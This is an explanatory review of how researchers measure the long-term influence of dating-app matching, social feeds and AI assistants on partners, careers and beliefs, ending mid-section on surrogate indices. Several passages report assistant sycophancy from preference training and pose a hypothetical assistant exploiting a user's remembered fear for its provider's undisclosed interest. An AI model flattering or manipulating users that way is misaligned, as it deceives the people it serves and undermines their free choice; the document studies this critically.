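# Measuring the slow influence of matching, feed and assistant algorithms on partner choice, careers and beliefs

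## What these algorithms do and what it means to say they influenced a decision

An algorithmic intermediary is a system that selects, orders or writes what a person sees when making a choice. Examples include dating apps, job sites, social media feeds and AI assistants such as ChatGPT. People took advice on whom to marry and what work to do long before these systems existed. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical paper about recommendation software, points out that people choose careers because a relative thinks they would flourish in them, and feel surer of a date whom friends have vetted, and that this seems quite rational. Software now makes many such suggestions to billions of people and revises them based on what each person did last time.

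Researchers disagree about how much these algorithms change the way people's lives turn out. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, and part arises because people use "influence" for several different comparisons, often without saying which one they mean.

### How each system produces what a person sees

A matching platform proposes people or jobs to each other, and nothing happens unless both sides agree, so the platform has to predict the behaviour of two people. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, describe the arithmetic on CoupLink, a Japanese dating service where mostly men send the first "like". For each possible pair the platform estimates four probabilities and multiplies them:

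chance of a match = P(he logs in) × P(he likes her) × P(she logs in) × P(she likes him back)

Suppose the four numbers are 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is 0.008. A second woman, whom he is twice as likely to like but who has a 0.1 chance of logging in and a 0.05 chance of liking him back, scores 0.0016. CoupLink shows each man a fixed number of the women with the highest products, so he sees women who are likely to answer, and they can differ a good deal from the women he would like most. The method also shows a small group of responsive women to a great many men at once, a form of congestion that Sekiya and colleagues set out to reduce.

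The big international dating apps publish descriptions of their matching algorithms but not the formulas. Tinder prioritizes people who are active at the same time and also uses distance, stated interests, similar photographs and each user's record of likes and "nopes". In 2025, Hinge introduced a deep-learning system that estimates both whom a user might like and who is likely to like that user back.

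A feed is the ordered stream of posts that a social media service shows a user. Only one side, the user, has to be interested. X, formerly Twitter, has made much of its code public, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the steps in the 2025 version. The software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Models predict how the user would react to each one. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or apparently unsafe, and a last step mixes in advertisements.

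X ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions. Li and Gao (2026) report in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that in the 2023 version a predicted reply counted 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. A post about a planning dispute might have a 10 per cent chance of a like, 2 per cent of a repost and 2 per cent of a reply, while a photograph of a dog might have chances of 30, 5 and 0.5 per cent. Counting only these three reactions, the planning dispute scores 0.34 and the dog about 0.27. In August 2026 X published new weights, which reduced the reply to 5. If the other two weights stay the same, the planning dispute falls to 0.17 and the dog to about 0.23, so the dog ranks first even though neither the posts nor the user's tastes have changed.

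Platforms rank posts by predicted reactions, though they presumably care more about whether their users are still there in five years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2023 essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that a click arrives at once, whereas there is no good way to connect one choice of post to a long-term result. Platforms therefore use engagement as a stand-in and correct it. A simplified formula that Brown reproduces adds ten times the probability of a share and subtracts ten times the probability that the post is clickbait. Outsiders can rarely check the real numbers. Even in X's published code, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the company had left out.

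An assistant writes new text instead of ranking existing items. Its language model uses the conversation so far to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of a word, picks one, adds it to the reply and repeats this until the reply is complete. Developers train the model first on a very large body of text and then on judgements about which replies are better. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes how assistants differ from feeds. An assistant can address an objection the user has just raised. Users describe their fears and relationships to it in words, while a feed has to infer them from clicks. The same assistant may advise on a job, a marriage and a purchase, and if the user has memory switched on, a detail from one session can shape the next. The paper adds that training on people's preferences can favour answers that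 match a user's beliefs over true ones, which is one source of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. These differences make it plausible that assistants influence users more strongly than feeds do, but Li and colleagues call this a hypothesis.

### How many people this concerns

More than a billion people use AI. The best long series on dating comes from the United States, where *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults* (Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong, 2026) puts the share of heterosexual couples who met online at over 40 per cent by 2021, about four times the level of the early 2000s. These are shares of the couples who met in a given year. The share among all living couples is lower because many of them met long before the web.

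In the underlying survey, people describe how they met their partners, and researchers sort the answers. Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2019), in *Disintermediating your friends*, found that 22 per cent of heterosexual couples who met in 2009 met online, as did about 39 per cent of those who met in 2017. Meeting online overtook meeting through friends around 2013. About 65 per cent of same-sex couples who met in 2017 met online. Of the couples in the 2017 survey who met online, 89 per cent had been complete strangers.

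The share of couples introduced by a matching algorithm must be smaller than the survey's "over 40 per cent", because "online" includes Facebook and other social networks as well as dating services. The newest data points also rest on few people. The 2017 survey had 3,510 respondents, of whom 1,722 answered again in 2022 (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2023, *How Couples Meet and Stay Together 2017*), and only those who had found a new partner in between provide data on 2021.

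A more recent poll, SSRS's *Online Dating 2026* (2026), found that 37 per cent of US adults had used a dating site or app and that 6 per cent were using one in January 2026. Half of those who had ever used one had been in a committed relationship with someone they met that way.

### Influence as a difference between two courses of events

SSRS also asked users what effect the apps had had on their dating and relationships. Forty-seven per cent said it was neither positive nor negative, 33 per cent said mostly positive and 20 per cent said mostly negative. These answers are hard to interpret because the question asks people to compare their lives with what would have happened without the apps, which they could not observe.

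An intermediary influenced a decision to the extent that what happened differs from what would have happened otherwise. If Y(1) is how a person's life goes with the intermediary and Y(0) is how it goes without, the influence is Y(1) − Y(0), but we can observe only one of the two terms for the same person at the same time. The definition also leaves open what "otherwise" means, which could be at least four things.

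Suppose Hanna, a 31-year-old vet, moves to a new city and joins a dating app. In her first week she sees Tomas's profile and likes it, and he likes hers back. Three years later they live together. Did the app's algorithm influence her choice of partner?

One possible "otherwise" is a world without the service. Hanna might have met somebody at work or through a neighbour, or she might still be single. This comparison covers everything about the app, including the large pool of strangers, the privacy, the phone in her pocket and the ranking. It also depends on who goes without the app. Hanna's friends might have found her someone if nobody had had it, but if she alone had stayed off it, they would still have been using it and out of the habit of introducing people. Büyükeren and colleagues compare outcomes with and without the service in a natural experiment (a study that uses an accident of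 timing or place instead of random assignment). Tinder recruited its early users through fraternities and sororities, the student societies of American colleges, so the researchers could compare how members and other students on the same campuses changed after the launch. They estimate the effect of Tinder's arrival, so their results cannot show whether a different ordering of the profiles would have mattered.

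To isolate the algorithm's influence, the comparison has to keep the service fixed and change the algorithm. Hanna has the app either way, but one version ranks people by the highest chance of a match and the other limits how often any one person appears. Because Tomas is popular, fewer women see him under the second rule, and Hanna may not be one of them. Sekiya and colleagues tested such a change on CoupLink, using the new method in one region of Japan and the old one in two others. Likes increased, but when they counted everyone, the change in a like receiver's probability of getting a match over the following two weeks was too small to distinguish from zero.

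A narrower comparison changes one design feature and keeps the ranking formula the same. On Hinge, users can mark a preference as a dealbreaker, and paying subscribers can set preferences about family plans. Suppose Hanna pays and makes wanting children a dealbreaker. Tomas wants children but has answered "prefer not to say". Under Hinge's rules, her paid filter and his answer keep him out of her feed, whatever the algorithm predicts about the two of them.

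The last comparison is between one recommendation and another. One evening Hanna looks at twenty profiles and stops; Tomas was the nineteenth. If he had been the twenty-first, she might have ended up with another man, and in that sense a single recommendation changed her life. But the other man would probably have been of similar age and education, since the same app would have proposed him to the same woman. A researcher with data on partners' ages, schooling and income would record almost no difference. Single recommendations can therefore have very little effect on the kind of partner people end up with, even if a great many people would have different spouses without them. Whether thousands of small nudges in one direction add up to a different kind of outcome is a separate question.

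The result of one of these comparisons does not carry over to the others. An app may change who marries whom even if two rival rankings within it produce much the same couples, so a trial that finds no difference between the rankings does not show what effect the app as a whole has had. In public debate, people often confuse the effect of the app with the effect of its ranking, usually by attributing a figure about the spread of online dating to "the algorithm".

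### What a trial measures

Although we can't know how Hanna's life would have gone otherwise, we can estimate the average for many people. A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck, and the outcomes in one group can be used to estimate what would have happened, on average, to the other.

Suppose a dating app randomly invites 1,000 of 2,000 users to switch on a new ranking, while the other 1,000 keep the old one. After six months, the invited users have had an average of 4.5 first dates each and the others 4.0. The difference of 0.5 dates is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people followed their assignment.

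Only 500 of the invited users switched the new ranking on. They averaged 6 dates, and the 500 who ignored the invitation averaged 3. Comparing the 6 with the uninvited group's average of 4 gives an effect of 2 dates, which is too high because people who switch on a new feature are keener on dating to begin with. The uninvited group contains about 500 equally keen people, who averaged 5, so the new ranking added 1 date for those who used it. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the share who took up the offer (0.5 ÷ 0.5) gives the same answer, provided that an ignored invitation has no effect of its own.

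To compare this effect with effects on other outcomes, such as wages or political attitudes, researchers divide it by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the outcome varies across people. If the number of dates has an SD of 5, the intention-to-treat effect of 0.5 dates is 0.1 SD. If the outcome has a bell-shaped distribution, a shift of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.44 dates either way, so an effect of 0.5 is just large enough to distinguish from zero. An effect half as large would fall within that margin, and detecting it as reliably would take four times as many people.

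In dating, invited and uninvited users compete for the same partners, so some of the extra dates in one group may be dates that the other group lost. This effect of one person's treatment on another person's outcome is called interference, and here it would make the new ranking look better than it is.

### Influence, manipulation and help

People ask for advice because they want it to affect what they do. An adviser with no influence would be useless, so evidence of influence does not by itself count against an assistant or app.

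Li and colleagues reserve the word manipulation for influence that undermines free choice by exploiting a person's vulnerabilities or hiding its purpose, which excludes persuasion by good reasons. Suppose Hanna, two months into a relationship with Tomas, asks an assistant whether to move in with him. The assistant reminds her that they have never talked about money, and she decides to wait. Now suppose instead that the assistant's provider also runs a dating service and has an undisclosed interest in keeping her single, and that she decides to wait because the reply exploits a fear of abandonment she mentioned weeks before. A trial that recorded only whether users moved in would find the same effect in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers would have to examine what the assistant wrote, what information it used and what the provider was trying to achieve. An attempt at manipulation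 can also be objectionable even if it fails and there is no influence to measure.

Help is hard to define. One possible definition is influence towards what a person wants on reflection, which Brown, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, separates from what the person wants on impulse. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but would rather paint if she thought about it. He thinks current feeds do badly by that standard because they rely on behavioural signals that reveal little about what people would endorse, though he also thinks an unexpected suggestion can prompt people to ask who they are. But earlier influences can also shape what people want on reflection. Brown accepts that people form some preferences only when somebody asks about them, and Li and colleagues note that what users choose today may partly reflect what a system showed them earlier. If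 years of recommendations have shaped what Hanna wants in a partner, her sincere satisfaction with Tomas is weaker evidence of help than it seems. It is still evidence, and an outsider would need a better standard than personal taste to overrule it.

To show that an intermediary did harm, someone must also name a bad outcome, explain why it is bad, and show that the intermediary caused it. In the Tinder study, for example, members of fraternities and sororities had on average 0.22 more sexual partners in a year after the launch than expected from the comparison with other students, and were 3.1 percentage points more likely to have had sex. These are effects of 0.07 to 0.08 SD, and it is for the students to say whether they are good, bad or neither. The students' mental health improved slightly, by about 0.03 SD. Reports of sexual assault rose by 2 percentage points from an average of 8.7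 per cent, which is also about 0.07 SD, and anyone would call that rise a harm.

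## How small effects add up, fade or become permanent

One week of recommendations probably affects a person much less than Tinder's arrival affected American students. The combined effect of several hundred such weeks depends mostly on how long each week's effect lasts.

### A weekly push and a weekly loss

Suppose a feed shifts some attitude of its users by b standard deviations every week, always in the same direction, and that a fraction r of the shift so far survives from one week to the next. Then

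shift this week = r × (shift last week) + b

The weekly persistence, r, is the fraction of the shift that remains after a week. If the feed adds b each week, the shift after n weeks is b(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r). When r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the shift approaches a ceiling of b/(1 − r). The shift levels off because the weekly loss grows with it until the loss nearly equals b. With b = 0.01 and r = 0.9, the ceiling is 0.10 SD, at which users would lose 0.01 SD each week and the feed would add 0.01 SD back.

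For a push of 0.01 SD a week, which is an illustration and not an estimate, the shifts in SD are:

| Weekly persistence (r) | After 8 weeks | After 1 year | After 5 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.057 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.077 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.52 | 2.6 | none |

The ceiling is ten times as high when r is 0.99 as when it is 0.9, but after eight weeks the shifts are 0.077 and 0.057 respectively. Eight weeks is a reasonable length for a trial, and a recent one on covert persuasion by a chatbot ran that long. A trial of that length would need about 38,000 people in each group to distinguish the two shifts reliably.

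Even that assumes the researchers already know b. If the push were 0.0136 SD and r were 0.9, the shift after eight weeks would also be 0.077, but with a ceiling of 0.14 instead of 1.0. A single measurement in week eight therefore can't distinguish a stronger push that fades from a weaker one that lasts. Measuring the same people again after the push has stopped helps. Eight weeks after it stops, 43 per cent of the shift would remain if r were 0.9, and 92 per cent if it were 0.99.

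Long (2023), in *Stability as an Outcome in Communication Research*, describes much the same model in words. His example is a conservative who ignores politics except for one partisan television programme a week. Each episode strengthens the viewer's political identity a little, some of that gain fades before the next episode, and the identity stabilises when the gains and losses balance. Long admits that nobody seems to have tested whether identities decay in this way when nothing opposes them. If they do, a person whose views never change may still be under steady influence. A year-long survey of the viewer would show no change, while a trial that removed the programme for half its audience would show an effect.

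### Choices and surroundings that outlast the push

Some choices are hard to reverse, so a brief influence on them can matter for decades. A school-leaver torn between nursing and accountancy may lean towards nursing for one evening because of something an assistant wrote. If she applies that evening, the assistant's influence can still affect her career after the leaning has faded.

Such choices add up across a population. Suppose 3 per cent of the single people in a group marry each year, and a dating app raises this to 3.3 per cent. After ten years, 26.3 per cent would have married without the app and 28.5 per cent with it, so the gap would have grown from 0.3 percentage points to more than 2. Some of the additional couples would have married later anyway, so the gap in the share of people who have ever married may eventually close, though the app may still have changed whom they married.

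An algorithm can also change a person's surroundings, which then keep influencing him without it. Someone who follows twenty new accounts on a feed's suggestion will see their posts every week until he unfollows them. In an experiment on X, users kept the accounts they had begun to follow under the algorithmic feed. Friends made through an app, or a city chosen for a job that a website suggested, work the same way. In the model, b continues after the algorithm is gone, so the shift stays near its ceiling instead of decaying.

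In a popular kind of trial, researchers switch off an algorithm that people have used for years and check whether their attitudes move back. If attitudes don't change, the result is hard to interpret, because the algorithm may never have had any influence, or its influence may persist through the accounts each person now follows.

### When the system learns from behaviour it has shaped

Recommenders learn from user behaviour that their own recommendations have partly shaped. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes the cycle in three steps: the platform collects data on behaviour, trains a model on it, and shows users the model's recommendations, which affect the behaviour it records next.

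In such a loop, the push can grow as the shift grows. A user who has moved slightly towards football videos watches more of them, so the next model recommends more. If the extra push each week is k times the existing shift, the ceiling becomes b/(1 − r − k). With b = 0.01 and r = 0.9, a k of 0.05 doubles the ceiling to 0.20 SD, and a k of 0.09 raises it to 1.0 SD. If k is 0.10 or more, there is no ceiling. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) cites evidence that people tire quickly of very similar content, which could make k negative. A k of −0.1 lowers the ceiling to 0.05 SD.

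Communication researchers described a loop of this kind on the user's side before they studied recommenders. In the reinforcing-spirals model, which Michael Slater proposed in 2007, people choose media that suit their views, the media strengthen those views, and people then choose more of the same. In one of the studies behind the model, violent media seemed to make adolescents more aggressive, and aggressive adolescents seemed to seek out more violent media. Most people don't become steadily more extreme, although two such effects, taken literally, imply that everyone would.

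Slater expected the process to regulate itself in most cases, because people have other interests and meet other opinions. Long gives the example of a conservative who spends her weekends running with people who may not share her politics. He expects runaway spirals mainly at unsettled times of life such as adolescence, and cites evidence that political identity is also much more likely to change around a marriage, a divorce or a move. If he is right, a trial of settled adults could miss effects on the people whom a feed or an assistant influences most.

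Evidence on adults fits this picture of stability, at least over short periods. In *News Framing and Preference-Based Reinforcement*, people chose between commentaries from two Austrian broadcasters during the Covid-19 pandemic. Their earlier judgement of how severe the situation was predicted their later judgement far better than their choice of commentary did (standardised coefficients of 0.83 and 0.15). The 0.15 may still overstate the commentary's effect, because people who choose different broadcasters also differ in other ways.

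*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports the best experiment on a feedback loop in a working recommender. One of China's largest short-video platforms had recruited 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these clips higher for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one clip had appeared, and the average user sees about 400 videos a day. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 others.

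Night-time use rose by 14.75 per cent that week, or 0.057 SD. In the weeks after the campaign, the increase never exceeded 6.9 per cent, but it was still 3.6 per cent in the eighth week. No single value of r fits this pattern. An r of about 0.84 would reduce the increase from 14.75 to 3.6 per cent over eight weeks, but would leave it at about 12 per cent after the first. About half the effect or more disappeared at once, and the rest faded slowly.

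Luo and colleagues think the remainder lasted because the boosted clip gave the recommender data it had lacked. It had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations devoted to games was 3.9 per cent larger in the boosted group than in the other group, and the share devoted to books was 2.4 per cent smaller. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans already watched.

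Random assignment gives strong evidence that the boost increased use. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers inferred the learning from changes in the feeds, and some users may just have got into the habit of staying up. The experiment also measured viewing, not beliefs. Even if the explanation is right, the platform may have discovered tastes that users already had rather than changed them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes between feedback loops that arise from biased data while preferences stay fixed and loops that arise because recommendations change preferences.

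Changed preferences are the more worrying possibility, and most of the work on them uses simulated users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) note in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period can therefore gain by moving users towards those tastes. In the simulation, such a system made all users' preferences nearly the same. A system optimised only for the next choice moved preferences in the same direction, but less far. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed spread out and drifted the opposite way.

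X's weighted sum of predicted reactions is more like the short-sighted system than the long-sighted one. But simulated users change however the modeller assumes they will, so the result shows that an incentive exists but gives little indication of its size on a real platform. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

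Other models produce different results because they make different assumptions about users. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) runs simulations that start from real datasets and finds that each person's consumption becomes less varied as the feedback loop runs, under every recommender tested. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) assume that users know the content is influencing them, and prove that such users can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in opinion by consuming less of it. How many real users behave this way has to be measured.

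Assistants could produce feedback loops in two ways. Li and colleagues point out that within a conversation, a user's next question may partly reflect the last answer. Between versions, developers train new models on ratings and comparisons that record immediate satisfaction. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) criticise this practice in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. If people who get used to flattery begin to rate it more highly, their ratings will make the next model more flattering.

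### The dispute over small effects

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether tiny effects deserve attention, and the usual starting point is an example from baseball. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, calculated that differences in skill between professional batters explain about a third of 1 per cent of the variation in whether a batter gets a hit in a single turn at bat. The median guess among 61 psychologists and graduate students at Yale had been 25 per cent.

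A baseball batter's skill matters over a season because luck averages out. Abelson assumed that batters' true averages have a mean of 0.270 and an SD of 0.025. On those figures, skill accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation in batting averages over 550 turns at bat, roughly a season. He suggested that advertising and teaching might work similarly, in which case studies of a single exposure would grossly understate their long-run importance.

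Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, extend the argument to everyday life. They imagine a new college student whose agreeableness correlates at only 0.05 with whether any one conversation goes well, about as strongly as batting skill correlates with a single hit. At 20 conversations a day, she reaches 550 in less than a month, and they expect the effect to show in her popularity. Small effects can also add up across people. A political campaign whose advertisement will reach 30 million viewers should care which of two versions is slightly more persuasive, even though hardly any viewer will notice the difference.

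The baseball analogy fits attitudes less well. A hit stays on the record for ever, so r is 1, and a batter's skill doesn't wear off between games, whereas the effect of last month's push on an attitude may have disappeared. Funder and Ozer accept that people get used to repeated stimuli and recover from them, but reply that consequences can accumulate even when the state behind them does not. Someone who comes home from a bad job slightly more irritable may recover every night, but two years of slightly more frequent quarrels could damage a marriage. It therefore matters whether an algorithmic intermediary affects a tally, such as applications sent or people met, or a state, such as confidence or warmth towards a party.

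In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues object that researchers now assume that small effects accumulate instead of showing that they do. They looked at 48 citations of another influential defence of small effects and found that 31 used it to justify the importance of some result. None of the citing articles considered an argument against that importance. Primbs et al. (2022) also warn that arguments for the importance of small effects could become a blanket justification for any small effect.

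Anvari and colleagues list processes that can enlarge an effect outside the laboratory, such as repetition and cascades, and others that can cancel it. In a trial with 61 million Facebook users, for example, messages encouraging people to vote also affected whether the recipients' close friends voted. But people also stop noticing a repeated stimulus, resist attempts to change them, or return to a set point, as happiness often does after a change in circumstances. Anyone who claims that an effect will accumulate should name the process, explain why the opposing ones are weaker, and state the claim in a form that others can test.

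That demand seems right, because a push of 0.01 SD a week can level off at 0.02 SD or never level off, depending on r. Anvari and colleagues make the same demand of people who dismiss small effects, asking them to say which process will cancel the effect and why. A tiny result in a short trial supports neither side until someone measures persistence.

### How many people a trial needs

Trials that could settle such questions have to be large. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, meaning that if the effect is as big as they suppose, the trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With the usual 5 per cent threshold for false alarms, and two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each group is

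n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in SD. For an effect of 0.03 SD, the size of the mental health improvement in the Tinder study, n is about 17,400.

Measuring people before the trial reduces the number needed, because researchers can then adjust for differences that existed from the start. If the earlier and later measurements have a correlation of ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.7, it falls from 17,400 people per group to about 8,900. A baseline measurement helps less in longer trials, because people change over the years and the correlation weakens. If it falls to 0.5, the trial needs about 13,100 people per group.

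Changes in rare events are harder to detect. For an event that happens to a proportion p of people in a year, the number of people needed per group, n, is roughly 15.7 × p(1 − p) divided by the square of the difference in proportions. If 3 per cent of people marry each year, a one-year trial needs about 51,000 people per group to detect a relative change of 10 per cent (from 3 to 3.3 per cent), and about 5 million per group to detect a relative change of 1 per cent (from 3 to 3.03 per cent). Measuring the outcome at baseline doesn't help here, because everyone in the trial starts out single.

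Following people for longer reduces the number needed. If the 10 per cent change continued for ten years and nobody dropped out, about 6,200 people per group would be enough to detect the gap between 26.3 and 28.5 per cent. Detecting a 1 per cent change over the same ten years would still require nearly 600,000 per group.

All these figures assume that everyone in the treated group gets the treatment. In the bedtime experiment, 18.5 per cent of the boosted group and 2.3 per cent of the other group received a reminder clip. The difference between the groups was therefore about a sixth of the effect on users who saw a clip because of the boost. Detecting an effect diluted that much takes nearly forty times as many people. Large platforms can run trials that large, but a university team that has to recruit and pay its participants usually can't.

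### Averages that hide opposite effects

Even a very large trial can miss an influence that moves people in different directions. Anvari and colleagues cite an evaluation of marriage programmes for American couples at eight sites. The programmes helped at one site, did harm at another and had no detectable effect at the other six. The programmes' designers had relied on research with middle-class couples, but many of the participants were poorer and had other priorities.

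A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. Funder and Ozer cite the statistician Andrew Gelman's example of a teaching method that raised students' grades by an average of 0.1 on a four-point scale. The average would be the same if a tenth of the students gained a whole point and the rest gained nothing. Li and colleagues describe a study in which social media use was associated with better mood in some adolescents, worse mood in others and neither in the rest, though these associations don't prove that social media use affected mood.

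If a feed moves half its users 0.2 SD to the left and half 0.2 SD to the right, the average effect is zero, however large the trial. If the direction is unrelated to users' earlier views, the spread of opinion grows by only 2 per cent, and a trial would need about 20,000 people per group to detect that. If the feed instead moves each person further in the direction they already leaned, the spread grows by about 17 per cent, which a trial with a few hundred people per group could detect. Trials that record people's initial views are therefore much better at detecting reinforcement of those views than at detecting scattered effects with no known pattern. Researchers can look for a pattern afterwards by comparing subgroups, but if they compare enough of them, some will differ by chance.

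## Experiments that run for years, and ways to predict long-term effects from short ones

Few of the randomised trials that platforms run last long enough to show whether an effect fades, levels off or keeps growing. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 specialists from online platforms and universities concluded about this problem at a one-day workshop. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. The companies care more about results over a quarter or a year, so they extrapolate from these shorter experiments.

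### Holdouts

A holdout is a random group of users who go without a feature, a new ranking rule or a new version of an assistant for a long time. If the platform withholds every change from the group, the eventual difference between these users and everyone else is the combined effect of all the changes, including those too small to detect in a single test.

Suppose a company makes 200 changes to its feed in three years, and each raises the time people spend there by 0.001 SD. A test of one change would need nearly 16 million people per group to detect its effect. If the effects last and add up, the total is 0.2 SD, and a holdout, which compares people who got all the changes with people who got none, would need only about 400 per group. Its result also includes the effects of changes strengthening or cancelling one another, which the company would miss if it added up 200 separate results.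 But a holdout measures only the combined effect, so it can't show which changes mattered.

A holdout requires engineers to keep an old version of the product working while some users go without improvements. Sigerson and colleagues also warn that long experiments are a skewed sample, because teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large, whether good or bad.

### Nine years without advertisements

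Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5 per cent of its users free of advertisements in their feeds. In 2022, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used this group, then about 14 million people, to study whether advertisements make Facebook less valuable to its users (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2025).

A calculation on each account's ID number randomly assigns the user to a condition, which stays the same for as long as the account exists. Users do not know which condition they are in. The median respondent had been on Facebook for more than 11 years by 2022, so the company must also have assigned many existing accounts when the holdout began.

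In March and April 2022, Facebook sent survey invitations to 9.6 million users in 13 countries. About 1.2 million saw the invitation, and 53,083 gave usable answers to the main question, which was whether they would stop using Facebook for a month for a stated sum. Each person got one take-it-or-leave-it offer, drawn at random from nine amounts between $5 and $100. To give people a reason to answer honestly, the researchers told them some of the offers would be real. They later emailed 381 people, of whom 170 accepted and 113 stayed off Facebook for the whole month and were paid.

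Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the share of people who refused each amount to estimate the sum at which half would refuse. It was $31.95 in the ad-free group and $31.04 among users who saw advertisements. The difference was not significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from users with advertisements valuing Facebook $3.06 a month less to valuing it $1.25 more. The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $3.18, which was about a tenth of what the service was worth to the median user and happened to equal Facebook's average monthly revenue per user worldwide at the time. The result is good evidence that advertisements don't greatly reduce Facebook's value to users, but the study could easily have missed a reduction of a dollar or two a month.

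Users who saw advertisements spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook. A company that judged the advertisements by time spent would therefore have reached a different conclusion from one that asked people what the service was worth to them.

Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and held a financial interest in it. A fifth, Nils Wernerfelt, was an employee during the research, and the other two had received unrestricted gifts from the company. Random assignment limits how much these ties could have affected the result, but only Meta could repeat the experiment.

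The published results cover how much people valued Facebook and how long they spent on it. They don't show whether years of advertising changed what people bought, how they voted, what they believed or how they felt. They also don't isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm, because both groups had a ranked feed. The comparison estimates the effect of removing advertisements for one person while everyone else still sees them. If Facebook removed them for everybody, its content and the products on offer might change.

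### How well short tests predict long ones

The workshop's participants thought that effects rarely change direction as an experiment goes on. In 95 per cent of 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months.

The size of an effect is less stable. When Pinterest added badges to its app, the number of daily users rose by 7 per cent, but the gain later shrank to 2.5 per cent. At Pandora, a music service, some effects of changing the number of advertisements more than doubled between the second month and the end of the first year. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its eventual size. If that effect follows the earlier formula, a seven-day test captures only about 15 per cent of its eventual size.

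Short-term effects sometimes reverse, particularly when a change affects the quality of what people see. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed that used fewer of the signals that demote clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users.

These experiments measured activity and revenue, and Sigerson and colleagues describe systematic public evidence as scarce even for those outcomes. Effects on political views or relationships could develop quite differently over time.

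### Separating an immediate effect from what users learn

If a search engine puts more advertisements on a page, clicks on them rise at once. Over the following months, users who keep seeing poor ones may learn to ignore advertisements. A long trial measures the two effects together, and small seasonal changes in the immediate effect can hide the learned one. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google separated the two.

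Google first runs an ordinary trial, showing one group the old page and another the new page for about three months. It then shows everyone the old page. Since both groups now see the same thing, any remaining difference in their behaviour must come from what they experienced earlier. Suppose users who have always had the old page click on 100 advertisements per 1,000 searches, and those returning from the new page click on 90. Then three months of the new page have made them 10 per cent less likely to click.

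This procedure measures learning only after the trial ends, so Google added another group. Every day it draws a fresh random sample from a large pool of users who normally see the old page, and shows them the new page for that day only. On day 90, the one-day users and the long-exposed users see the same page, but only the long-exposed users have had time to learn. If users click 100 times per 1,000 searches on the old page, one-day users click 130 times and long-exposed users 117 times, then the new page immediately raises clicks by 30 per cent, and learning reduces that new total by 10 per cent. Repeating the comparison every day shows how fast people learn.

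Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to Google's advertisements in this way. Each time, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off, much like the effect of a weekly push with a persistence below 1. Google later halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search page over two years, and reports that this was good for users and the business.

The method tracked browser cookies instead of people. Someone who deletes cookies or switches between a phone and a laptop may see both versions of the page, which would make the learned effect look smaller than it is. Researchers studying a feed could avoid this by following logged-in accounts. They could then compare survey answers from people who had used a new ranking for 90 days with answers from people who had used it for one day, to separate a lasting change in attitude from a reaction to that day's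 posts.

### Predicting marriages from matches

Some outcomes take longer to appear than any trial a company is likely to run. Medical researchers facing this problem often use a surrogate, a short-term outcome that predicts the long-term one, such as tumour size in place of survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one prediction.

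Their method needs two sets of people. In the experimental sample, researchers know who received the treatment, what happened to them soon afterwards and what they were like beforehand, but the long-term outcome lies in the future. The observational sample consists of other people whose short-term and long-term outcomes are both on record. Researchers use it to calculate the average long-term outcome Y for people with given surrogates S and given earlier characteristics X. This prediction is the surrogate index:

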